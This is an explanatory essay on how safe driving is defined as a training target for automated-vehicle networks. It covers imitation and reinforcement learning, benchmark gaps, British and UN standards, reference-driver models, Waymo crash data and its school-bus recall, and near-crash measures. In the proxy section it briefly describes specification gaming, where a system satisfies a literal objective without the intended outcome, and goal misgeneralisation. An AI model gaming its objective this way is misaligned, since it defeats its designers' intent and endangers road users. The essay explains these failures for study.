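# Defining safe and unsafe driving as targets for machine learning

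## How a driving network is trained and what it has to be told

Software in an automated vehicle determines, several times a second, where the vehicle goes next. Engineers once wrote nearly all of that software by hand, but many now train a neural network to do the job. The network is a mathematical function with millions or even billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure changes step by step until the output does well on some numerical measure. Choosing the measure is hard because it has to be something a computer can calculate. British law and a UN regulation hold automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which a court or an examiner can apply to a case but a training procedure cannot. Someone first has to turn "drive safely" into labels, recordings, rules or scores, and anything lost in that step will be missing from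 the network's training.

### What goes in and what comes out

A vehicle's policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the increasingly common "end-to-end" kind, in which a single network does the whole job. The network takes in camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the vehicle's own state, such as its speed. It outputs a trajectory, which is the vehicle's path and speed over the coming seconds. The trajectory is usually a series of waypoints, points that the vehicle should reach at set times. A controller converts the waypoints into steering and pedal movements, the vehicle covers the first stretch, and the policy plans again from new camera images. Researchers call the vehicle whose driving they control or judge the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from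 the traffic around it.

Some policies output steering, throttle and brake commands directly instead of waypoints. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this approach as more reactive. It also makes a plan harder to check before the car carries it out. An engineer can lay a planned path over a map and look for a collision, but steering angles must first be converted into a path using a model of the car.

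### Two cars, ten metres apart

Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight, dry road. The front bumper of the second car, the ego vehicle, is 10 metres behind the rear bumper of the first. At this speed, the ego vehicle covers 10 metres in half a second. If both cars hold their speed, they will never touch. Is the ego vehicle driving safely?

Part of the difficulty is that "safe" can describe a state, a trajectory or a policy. A state is the situation at one instant: where everything is and how fast it is moving. Nobody has collided in the two-car state, but that is weak comfort. A car doing 20 m/s five metres from a wall has not collided with anything either, and with brakes that take off 8 m/s every second it needs 25 metres to stop. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, give a definition that captures the difference. They start from a function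 $h$ that is positive whenever a state breaks a safety condition. The safety value of a state is then the highest $h$ that the vehicle will meet from there on, if it takes the best course open to it:

$$V(s_0)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $s_t$ is the state it leads to at time $t$. If $h$ marks contact with an obstacle, the car near the wall has an acceptable $h$ now but a positive $V$, because no policy can keep it from hitting the wall. For the follower, $V$ depends on what the car in front will do. The formula assumes that the present state and the ego vehicle's action determine the next state, so applying it here requires an assumption about how hard the car in front might brake.

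A trajectory includes the seconds before and after the instant. The leader may have just cut in, with the follower already easing off, or the follower may have stayed 10 metres behind for twenty minutes. Judging the policy also requires knowing how the follower would have reacted to events that didn't happen. A policy that always tailgates will produce many collision-free trajectories if the cars ahead never brake hard. The two numbers, 20 and 10, are not enough to determine any of this, and each way of defining safe driving makes different assumptions about the rest.

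### Labels, demonstrations, rewards and constraints

The simplest way to specify a target is to label examples. People or a simulator label driving clips "collision" or "no collision", "safe" or "unsafe", and a network learns to predict the label for driving it has not seen. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses crashes staged in simulation to train a component that estimates how likely a candidate sequence of actions is to end in a collision. A planner then gives risky candidates lower scores. Qu and colleagues also constrain the estimate so that it never rises when the car brakes harder, presumably because drivers often brake hard just before a crash and the network could otherwise learn to treat braking as the cause. Because a collision label records only the outcome, they also use an expert policy to label each state along the way with the action the car should have taken.

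Demonstrations leave the verdict out. A demonstration is a recorded example of driving, and imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce such examples. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training data are $N$ pairs of an observation $o_i$ and what the expert did next, $y_i$, and the procedure looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average mismatch $L$ as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

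This formula has no term for safety, so its only standard of safe driving is what the recorded drivers did. Even so, the survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* calls behaviour cloning the dominant way of training driving policies, understandably, since recordings are plentiful and nobody has to define safe driving. The drawback, as Qu and colleagues point out, is that logs of competent driving rarely contain failures, so they provide few examples of how to recover from mistakes.

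Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, a reward function returns a number for each step, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the total reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes this from imitation learning, in which the expert demonstrates the task instead of evaluating the behaviour. A designer who uses rewards does not need to know the right action in every situation, but does have to score a near miss, a jolt and a late arrival on the same scale.

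Some targets cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current step and not on history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of target, namely a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each kind includes cases that no such reward fits. One of their small examples can be adapted to driving. Suppose a car may take either of two bends fast but not both. If the three acceptable policies must all earn the same top score, speed cannot change the score at either bend, so the forbidden policy earns the top score too. If the acceptable policies may score differently, a small penalty for speed at each bend puts the forbidden policy last. In other cases, no reward fits even under this looser standard.

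A constraint sets a limit on a cost, and the policy must respect that limit even if exceeding it would earn more reward. The usual version, set out in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds up the cost over a trajectory and accepts a policy if the expected total stays below a threshold. Because the limit applies to an average, it can permit a very unsafe trip. If each second spent too close to the car in front adds one unit of cost, and an average of one unit per trip is allowed, then ninety-nine clean trips and one trip with a hundred seconds of tailgating meet the limit exactly. Li and colleagues object to such constraints for this reason and instead require $h(s_t)\le 0$ at every step. Their stricter condition still relies on a network that estimates $V$ from data, so they check the finished policy by experiment and do not treat the formula as a guarantee.

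Developers combine these forms. Yang and colleagues describe a common sequence in which the network first learns basic driving competence by imitation, then improves through rewards, comparisons between better and worse trajectories, or corrections from a stronger teacher policy.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Developers can test a policy in two ways. In an open-loop test, they feed it recorded observations and score its plan, but the car never carries out the plan, so the next observation comes from the recording regardless of the policy's output. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the plan, in a simulator or on a road, and the next observation depends on what the policy did. Some tests fall between the two. *DriveE2E* (2025) classifies tests by where the ego vehicle's observations come from and what controls the other vehicles. Its own benchmark simulates the observations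 but replays the surrounding traffic from a recording, so a car behind the ego vehicle will not react if the ego vehicle brakes. NAVSIM, the benchmark that most recent work reports, takes one plan made from recorded observations and simulates it for four seconds among traffic that does not react. For that reason, Yang and colleagues class the original version as open-loop.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading end-to-end models only on turns at junctions. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores close to a human driver's, and between 86 and 95 per cent of their plans for NAVSIM turns passed a strict check. When the same models drove turns themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed between 9 and 68 per cent, depending on model and simulator, even though the check was more lenient. Between 88 and 100 per cent of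 replayed human drives passed. The NAVSIM and simulator tests used different turns, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. However, Gao and colleagues tested for rendering flaws, late commands and inaccurate routes, and found that none of these accounted for the failures.

The researchers' results point to distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives. Every state in NAVSIM lies on or near the path of a human driver. A policy that drives itself makes small errors, which carry it into states that no human driver reached, where the next error may be larger. For one model, garage, the researchers measured how often the plan inside a junction strayed from a corridor one metre wide around the human path. It strayed on 2 to 3 per cent of frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and on 12 per cent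 when it started from positions garage had reached by itself. Turning the car by four degrees at the entry to the junction made garage fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed, and another model 14 of 44. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres almost never caused a failure.

Distribution shift also has causes outside the policy, such as snow, or a city whose junctions look unlike those in the recordings. It does not explain every disagreement between the two kinds of test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise a manoeuvre that is acceptable but differs from the recorded one. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement to waypoints that each lie close to the recorded path but can together require physically implausible accelerations and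 jerks.

### A wrong target, or a target not learned

A specification states what counts as acceptable behaviour precisely enough to check a trajectory against it, for example "the gap never falls below 20 metres". Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, note that a behaviour has traditionally either met a specification or not, and they argue that driving also needs graded specifications, with some requirements ranked above others. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* borrows two more terms from engineering. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was the right one. The follower in the two-car scene immediately fails verification against the 20-metre rule. Validation is harder, but the rule itself would probably fail it, because cars in a queue moving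 at walking pace can safely be closer than 20 metres.

When people can't measure what they want, they measure a substitute, called a proxy. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task the designer has in mind, the proxy objective the designer gives the system, and what the system actually does. A mismatch can occur between the task and the proxy or between the proxy and the system's behaviour, and these two failures need different fixes.

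If the gap is between the task and the proxy, the target is wrong. A common open-loop proxy for good driving is displacement, the average distance between the planned waypoints and the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the displacement of seven published methods with their scores in a closed-loop benchmark, where each method has to drive. It found no significant correlation, though seven is a small sample. The method with the smallest displacement came second to last in the benchmark, and the method that drove best had a displacement about a quarter larger. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a simple network with no view of the road, given only the car's own speed and acceleration, matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset.

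*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) relays a classification of faulty proxies that also applies to driving. A reward may give the wrong weights to the right properties, such as arrival time and comfort. It may measure the wrong property, such as distance in metres when the danger also depends on speed. Or it may measure the right property over too narrow a range, as when a collision count leaves out cyclists. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the faulty measure rewards. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the result specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended.

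In the other failure, the stated target is intact but the network learns something else. Qu and colleagues mention a form that imitation learning is prone to, in which the policy picks up on things that merely accompany the expert's action and misses what caused it. If the follower's recordings come from a road where the leader always brakes at the same bridge, a network could match every recording by learning to brake at the bridge, and then fail to react when a leader brakes anywhere else. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skill but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

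When a car drives dangerously, an engineer with a written specification can check the trajectory against it. If the car met the specification, the specification needs changing, and if it didn't, the training does. A network trained by imitation has no written specification to check against. When such a network enters a junction four degrees off line and runs off the road, the recordings contain no example of what a driver should do from there. One engineer may conclude that the recordings covered too narrow a range of turns, and another that the network failed to learn turning from good examples, but they can't determine from the data who is right.

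## The careful and competent human driver as a standard

The careful and competent driver of British law and the UN rules is not drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so the standard is higher than the average of everyone on the road. It is difficult to say how much higher, because neither the law nor the rules set a figure.

### The UN rules and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do the whole job of driving, if only under set conditions. The rules come as two texts with the same technical basis. The UN Regulation binds the contracting parties that apply it, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including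 the United States, China and Canada, and each member decides whether to write it into law. The binding text, Regulation No. 185, is still formally a draft. A United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

Both texts specify what the manufacturer must demonstrate but leave much of the method open. The system must obey traffic law, avoid collisions and have a safe fallback when something goes wrong. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, and monitor and report on its vehicles once they are on the road.

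The manufacturer brings this material together in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the vehicle copes with cars that cut in front of it. The argument could be that engineers tested it over the whole range of gaps and speeds on the roads where it will operate, and the evidence would be the results from simulation, track and road tests. An authority then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), when the drafts came before the forum in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

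There is good reason to avoid a fixed exam, since a network that has practised the same twenty cut-ins can pass them all and still fail a new one. Without a fixed exam, however, the rules contain no formula for the careful and competent driver, and manufacturers may end up using different ones. A British proposal of 31 May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept. The manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver or with a list of expected behaviours. Further proposed wording in the same document adds that manufacturers may combine approaches and that no single approach is presumed better.

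The law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes a requirement that the system not rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. A manufacturer therefore can't release a mediocre driving system and let it improve on the road by adjusting its own parameters. Developers have to apply their definition of safe driving before the software reaches the vehicle.

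### Britain's draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads become safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, but the government has not yet issued a final version. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government would lay the final text before it in 2027.

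The choice of standard goes back to a review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. They considered requiring automated vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Applying the first standard requires an account of how a competent and careful person drives, the second requires a ruling on who was to blame for each crash, and the third requires crash rates for comparable roads. Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, and the commissions left the choice to ministers.

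The government has now proposed equivalence with the careful and competent driver, after asking the public what the phrase means. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a companion document with the same main title, summarises the 80 responses. Most respondents described behaviours, such as smooth braking and particular attention to vulnerable road users. A few said that no definition was possible, and pointed out that the courts have never set an absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving either. The department concluded that no clear definition had emerged, and sorted the behaviours into five themes: vehicle control; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions.

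From these themes, and from some matters peculiar to automated vehicles, it drew ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. maintain control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
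8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

Software can check parts of this list against a trajectory. Speed limits are numerical, and so is the Highway Code's advice to stay at least two seconds behind the car in front on fast roads. The follower in the two-car scene, half a second behind at 20 m/s, falls short of that. Most of the other principles depend on words that someone has to interpret, such as a "contextually appropriate" response to a hazard or being "considerate" around children and cyclists. The draft also doesn't rank the principles. A car that slows sharply in light rain may follow the fourth principle by keeping a safe margin but violate the fifth by surprising the driver behind. A developer who turns the list into a reward has to decide how much weight to give each principle.

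Under the tenth principle, when someone judges a vehicle's safety by comparing it with human drivers, or by using data from them, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A developer could filter training demonstrations by the same criteria, although a camera that records the road won't always show whether the driver was distracted.

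Many of the objections concern how high the standard should be. Some respondents thought that matching careful and competent humans was unambitious for machines that never get tired, and that it implied accepting the present number of road deaths. Others, notably from industry, replied that nobody had defined or could measure a higher standard, and the department agreed that no definition exists. The lack of a definition is a weak reason to prefer the lower standard, which isn't clearly defined either. The department argued more convincingly that a higher standard would add to the UN requirements and could delay vehicles that would already make the roads safer.

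### Judging behaviour or judging results

The department also had to choose whether to define safety by how a vehicle drives or by what happens as a result. Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined to include one. Early fleets will be too small to show a statistically significant difference, and crash rates vary between types of road. Most importantly, collision figures only become available after the vehicles have been authorised and are in use, whereas an examiner can assess behaviour beforehand. A behavioural standard is also easier to apply to a single incident, when a regulator has to decide whether a vehicle drove badly or was unlucky.

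Those who favour judging safety by outcomes argue that a machine need not drive like a person to be safe. It may see in directions a human can't and react sooner, so testing it against a list of good human habits could penalise harmless differences. Securing outcomes is also the purpose of the Act. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) favoured outcomes in its comments on earlier EU rules. It asked for acceptance criteria stricter than the current safety level for the same service or area, based on recent accident data, and warned that relying on old national averages could let safety deteriorate.

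The case for defining the standard by behaviour assumes, as the department openly states, that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That inference is reasonable for people, because someone who drives well for an hour has probably also learned to recognise a wheelchair user. A network may brake smoothly and signal correctly yet have a gap in its training that no examiner thought to look for. Several respondents raised this worry about wheelchair users in particular, and others noted that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain scenarios. Unlike one driver's blind spot, such an error affects every car that runs the same software.

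Behaviour is a more practical training target than outcomes because a developer can score every second of a drive, while serious crashes are too rare to provide much feedback. But behaviour is still a proxy for safety, and only outcomes can show whether it is a good one. The Act partly allows for this by requiring the transport secretary to report each year on how the vehicles perform on the road.

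### Examiners and reference drivers

According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Assessors would judge an automated lane-keeping system against categories taken from human driving standards. British agencies have similarly adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially for commercial pilot schemes. A network could be scored on the faults that examiners record, and with enough marked drives a second network could learn to predict those marks. Examiners would still decide what counts as hesitation or an unsafe gap. A test drive is also unlikely to include the rare events that matter most.

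UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021 and covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, defines the driver much more exactly. Its guidance uses a simple model of a competent and careful human to separate collisions that a system should prevent from those it could not be expected to prevent. When another car cuts in, the model driver starts to assess the risk once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Assessing the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

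These values are enough to calculate the smallest gap at which the model driver avoids a collision. Let $\Delta v$ be the closing speed, $\tau$ the delay before braking (here 1.15 seconds), $T$ the time the brakes take to build up and $a$ the full deceleration. If the other car holds its speed, and $\Delta v$ is large enough that the ego vehicle is still closing when the brakes reach full force, the gap is

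$$d=\Delta v(\tau+T)-\frac{aT^2}{6}+\frac{(\Delta v-aT/2)^2}{2a}$$

The first two terms give the distance closed before the brakes reach full force, and the last gives the distance closed afterwards. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the other car at 10 m/s, $d$ is about 21 metres. A system that crashes after a cut-in at 23 metres has failed to match the model driver, who would have avoided the crash, but at 15 metres the model driver would have crashed too.

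A developer could run a policy through thousands of simulated cut-ins and count the preventable crashes, but the count depends heavily on the reaction time assumed for a human driver. Some respondents to the British call for evidence cited 1.6 seconds as the time that courts consider reasonable. If that value replaces 1.15 seconds, the gap needed to avoid a crash rises to about 25.5 metres, and the crash at 23 metres becomes excusable. Choosing between the two values means judging how quickly a careful driver ought to react.

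The model also takes the starting position as given. If the follower in the two-car scene stays 10 metres behind and the leader brakes at full force, the model driver can't stop in time either. Judged by the model alone, the follower would be excused for the crash, though most people would blame the follower for being so close. Regulation 157 addresses this by setting separate minimum gaps, which reach 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, at 60 km/h.

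A fixed reaction time is also a crude description of people, who respond almost at once to some events and slowly to others. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has developed a reference driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its response time depends on how quickly events contradict what the driver expected. For example, a driver passing a side road expects a waiting car to stay there. The model responds faster if the car lurches out than if it creeps forward, because the evidence builds up more quickly. Waymo's researchers fitted this relationship to the responses of real drivers in traffic conflicts.

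In 2022 Waymo compared its model of an attentive human driver with its own driving system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. Each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent. The set of crashes was small, and Waymo built both the model and the system. The comparison is still more informative than a crash count, because it identifies collisions that an attentive human could not have avoided. A network could be scored on whether it avoids each collision and, if not, on how hard it hits, but people would still have to choose the conflicts and decide when the evidence of danger first appeared. The Department for Transport suggests that an "ideal human driver" of this kind may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions. The ideal driver is arguably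 a stricter standard, since even careful drivers have to look away to check their mirrors.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, base their "reasonable driver" test on negligence law. A court asks whether a human who drove as the vehicle did would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer is responsible, however good the fleet's record is. Suppose a fleet kills half as many people per mile as human drivers do, but one of its cars hits a pedestrian in plain view on a clear day. The fleet could meet a standard based on averages, but the car's driving in that crash would still fail the reasonable-driver test.

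The careful and competent driver standard protects the individual victim in a way that fleet averages can't, and it lets a court consider details that no one thought to put into a formula. It also gives a developer much less to train on. A verdict could label one incident, but verdicts are few and arrive long after the event. A developer who wants more labels would have to predict how courts would judge driving that never came before them.

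## Labels from crashes and near-crashes

Using crashes as labels seems to avoid the need to guess a court's verdict, since a vehicle's sensors usually record whether it hit something. But crashes are rare, and a crash on a vehicle's record is not always evidence about how that vehicle was driven.

### How many miles a crash record needs

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated how far a vehicle must drive before its crash record can show that it is safe. They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a vehicle would need more than 30 million miles to support the claim that it drives as safely as a person. They also argued that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises the distance to 30 billion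 miles.

The mathematics is short. If a fatal accident has probability $p$ in each hour, the chance of driving $1/p$ hours without one is

$$(1-p)^{1/p}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37$$

The paper proves a looser bound, that the chance is at least $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. Either way, a vehicle that kills at the human rate could well drive 30 million miles without a death, and nobody could then tell it apart from a vehicle that never kills anyone. Driving about three times as far would cut the chance of a record without deaths to 5 per cent.

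The count also has to restart whenever the planning software changes, because one new line of code can introduce a new way to fail. This requirement is very hard to meet for a network in training, since every training step changes its parameters.

A developer could instead train a network on other drivers' crashes to recognise danger, but crashes are rare, even counting minor ones. Human drivers in the US cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, or roughly one every 8,000 hours at 30 miles per hour. A network that labelled every hour "no crash" would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time without learning anything about danger.

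Simulation can supply as many crashes as a developer wants, as in the SAFER experiments, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify the simulated crash rate. A simulator that predicts one policy's real accident rate almost perfectly may still be wrong about a new policy's. The new policy might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash, and the simulator may have no model of that confusion.

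### The crash record of driverless fleets

Driverless vehicles have now driven far enough for some comparisons with human drivers, though mainly for Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its vehicles were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

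Waymo's vehicles had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55 crashes. Those figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo's vehicles and 58 for human drivers. The count is small, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85 to 99 per cent.

The human baseline comes from police reports in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. It also raises the baseline for injury crashes, because the US government estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

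In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body. They used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's vehicles drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Companies then had to report almost any contact, so the researchers read 736 accounts from all the companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Only 22 per cent met this standard, even counting the "maybes". Of the crashes that met it, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver.

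| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Ran into the back of another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Cyclist involved | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

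The overall difference is well beyond chance. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, and its interval includes rates well below and well above the human rate. Waymo's longer record makes the lower rate more likely, because it has 9 cyclist injury crashes compared with the 65 expected from the baseline.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among Waymo's vehicles, but the vehicles had driven too few miles to show that their fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have had about a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over 50 million miles. The injury comparison is also complicated because nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had no occupants who could be injured.

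The 64 crashes would be misleading as training labels. The researchers judged that the Waymo vehicle was the main contributor in five of them and possibly in five more. It was standing still in 28 of the crashes. A developer who labelled the last few seconds before every crash "unsafe" would teach a network that waiting at a red light is dangerous. Removing those cases would require judging who was to blame, which crash labels were supposed to avoid.

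The comparison with the human average also uses a lower standard than the careful and competent driver, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating that average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo can't easily turn NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

### Waymo and the school buses

A vehicle can break a rule that protects children without affecting any of these figures. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that shows its stop signals and stay stopped until the bus has finished. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped or slowed down for a school bus but then drove on too early.

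*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. Waymo had designed its vehicles to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the software then sometimes misclassified a vehicle waiting for a school bus as an obstruction. The vehicle then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

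NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo updated its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email to Waymo that the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents and had asked the company to keep its vehicles off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

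Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, cited a rate of pedestrian injury crashes twelve times lower than that of human drivers. A low crash rate is compatible with the defect because passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash. The law requires drivers to wait because a child may run out from in front of the bus, but on nearly every occasion no child does, and a crash label would mark those drives as safe. Fleet totals also combine miles from many software releases, so a fault that appears in one release is averaged with years of driving without it.

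The incidents continued after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a bus picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant wrongly answered no. The vehicle then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so comparing the vehicle with surrounding traffic would not have exposed the error either.

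NHTSA opened a second investigation on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update was complete. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and is still open. NHTSA wants to know whether the update works and what caused the later incidents. The January case suggests that at least some had a different cause from the recalled defect. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Later changes may have solved the problem, but a vehicle only gets a citation if a camera or a police officer catches it.

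### Measuring a near-crash

When crashes provide too few events, researchers look for conflicts. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) defines a conflict as a situation in which road users come so close that they risk colliding if their speed and direction stay the same. A quantity that stands in for crash risk is called a surrogate safety measure. The data often come from overhead video or from naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers make their ordinary trips in cars fitted with sensors.

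The most common measures for one car following another are time-to-collision (TTC) and time headway. If the gap is $d$, the follower's speed $v_F$ and the leader's speed $v_L$, then

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{v_F-v_L}\quad\text{when } v_F>v_L,\qquad\qquad \text{headway}=\frac{d}{v_F}$$

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until impact if neither car changes speed or course. It is infinite when the follower is not gaining on the leader. Headway is the time the follower needs to reach the point where the leader's rear bumper is now, and it doesn't depend on the leader's speed.

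Post-encroachment time (PET) is more useful where paths cross. If one road user leaves the crossing area at time $t_1$ and another enters it at $t_2$, $\text{PET}=t_2-t_1$. For example, if a cyclist leaves the crossing area 1.2 seconds before a car enters it, the PET is 1.2 seconds. PET requires no guess about future movement, but it can be calculated only after the encounter is over.

Harsh braking is the easiest to record because a phone can measure it. Kalantari and colleagues count any deceleration above 0.31 g (about 3 m/s²) as harsh braking.

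A threshold turns each measure into a label. For TTC, a computer calculates the value at every instant of a recording, finds the lowest, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{unsafe} & \text{if } \min_t \text{TTC}(t)<\tau\\ \text{safe} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Published thresholds range from about 1.5 to 4 seconds for TTC and from about 0 to 6 seconds for PET. A recording whose lowest TTC is 2.5 seconds is therefore unsafe by one published standard and safe by another. For headway, Kalantari and colleagues note that risk generally increases below two seconds, and their data come from a European project that classifies headways of 2.5 seconds or more as safe.

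The length of the recording also matters, because short windows pick up noise and averaging over a long window can hide a brief emergency. Time to collision (TTC) is also used as a term in the NAVSIM benchmark's score and as a filter for finding examples of driving to avoid.

### When the leader brakes

In the two-car scene, both cars travel at 20 m/s with 10 metres between them. The closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the follower counts as safe under any TTC threshold. But its headway is half a second, which counts as unsafe under all the headway thresholds above.

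Suppose the leader now brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard one second later. During that second the leader travels 17 metres and the follower 20, so the gap shrinks to 7 metres. The follower is then 6 m/s faster. Because both cars now slow at the same rate, it stays 6 m/s faster and closes the gap in another 1.2 seconds. They collide 2.2 seconds after the leader braked.

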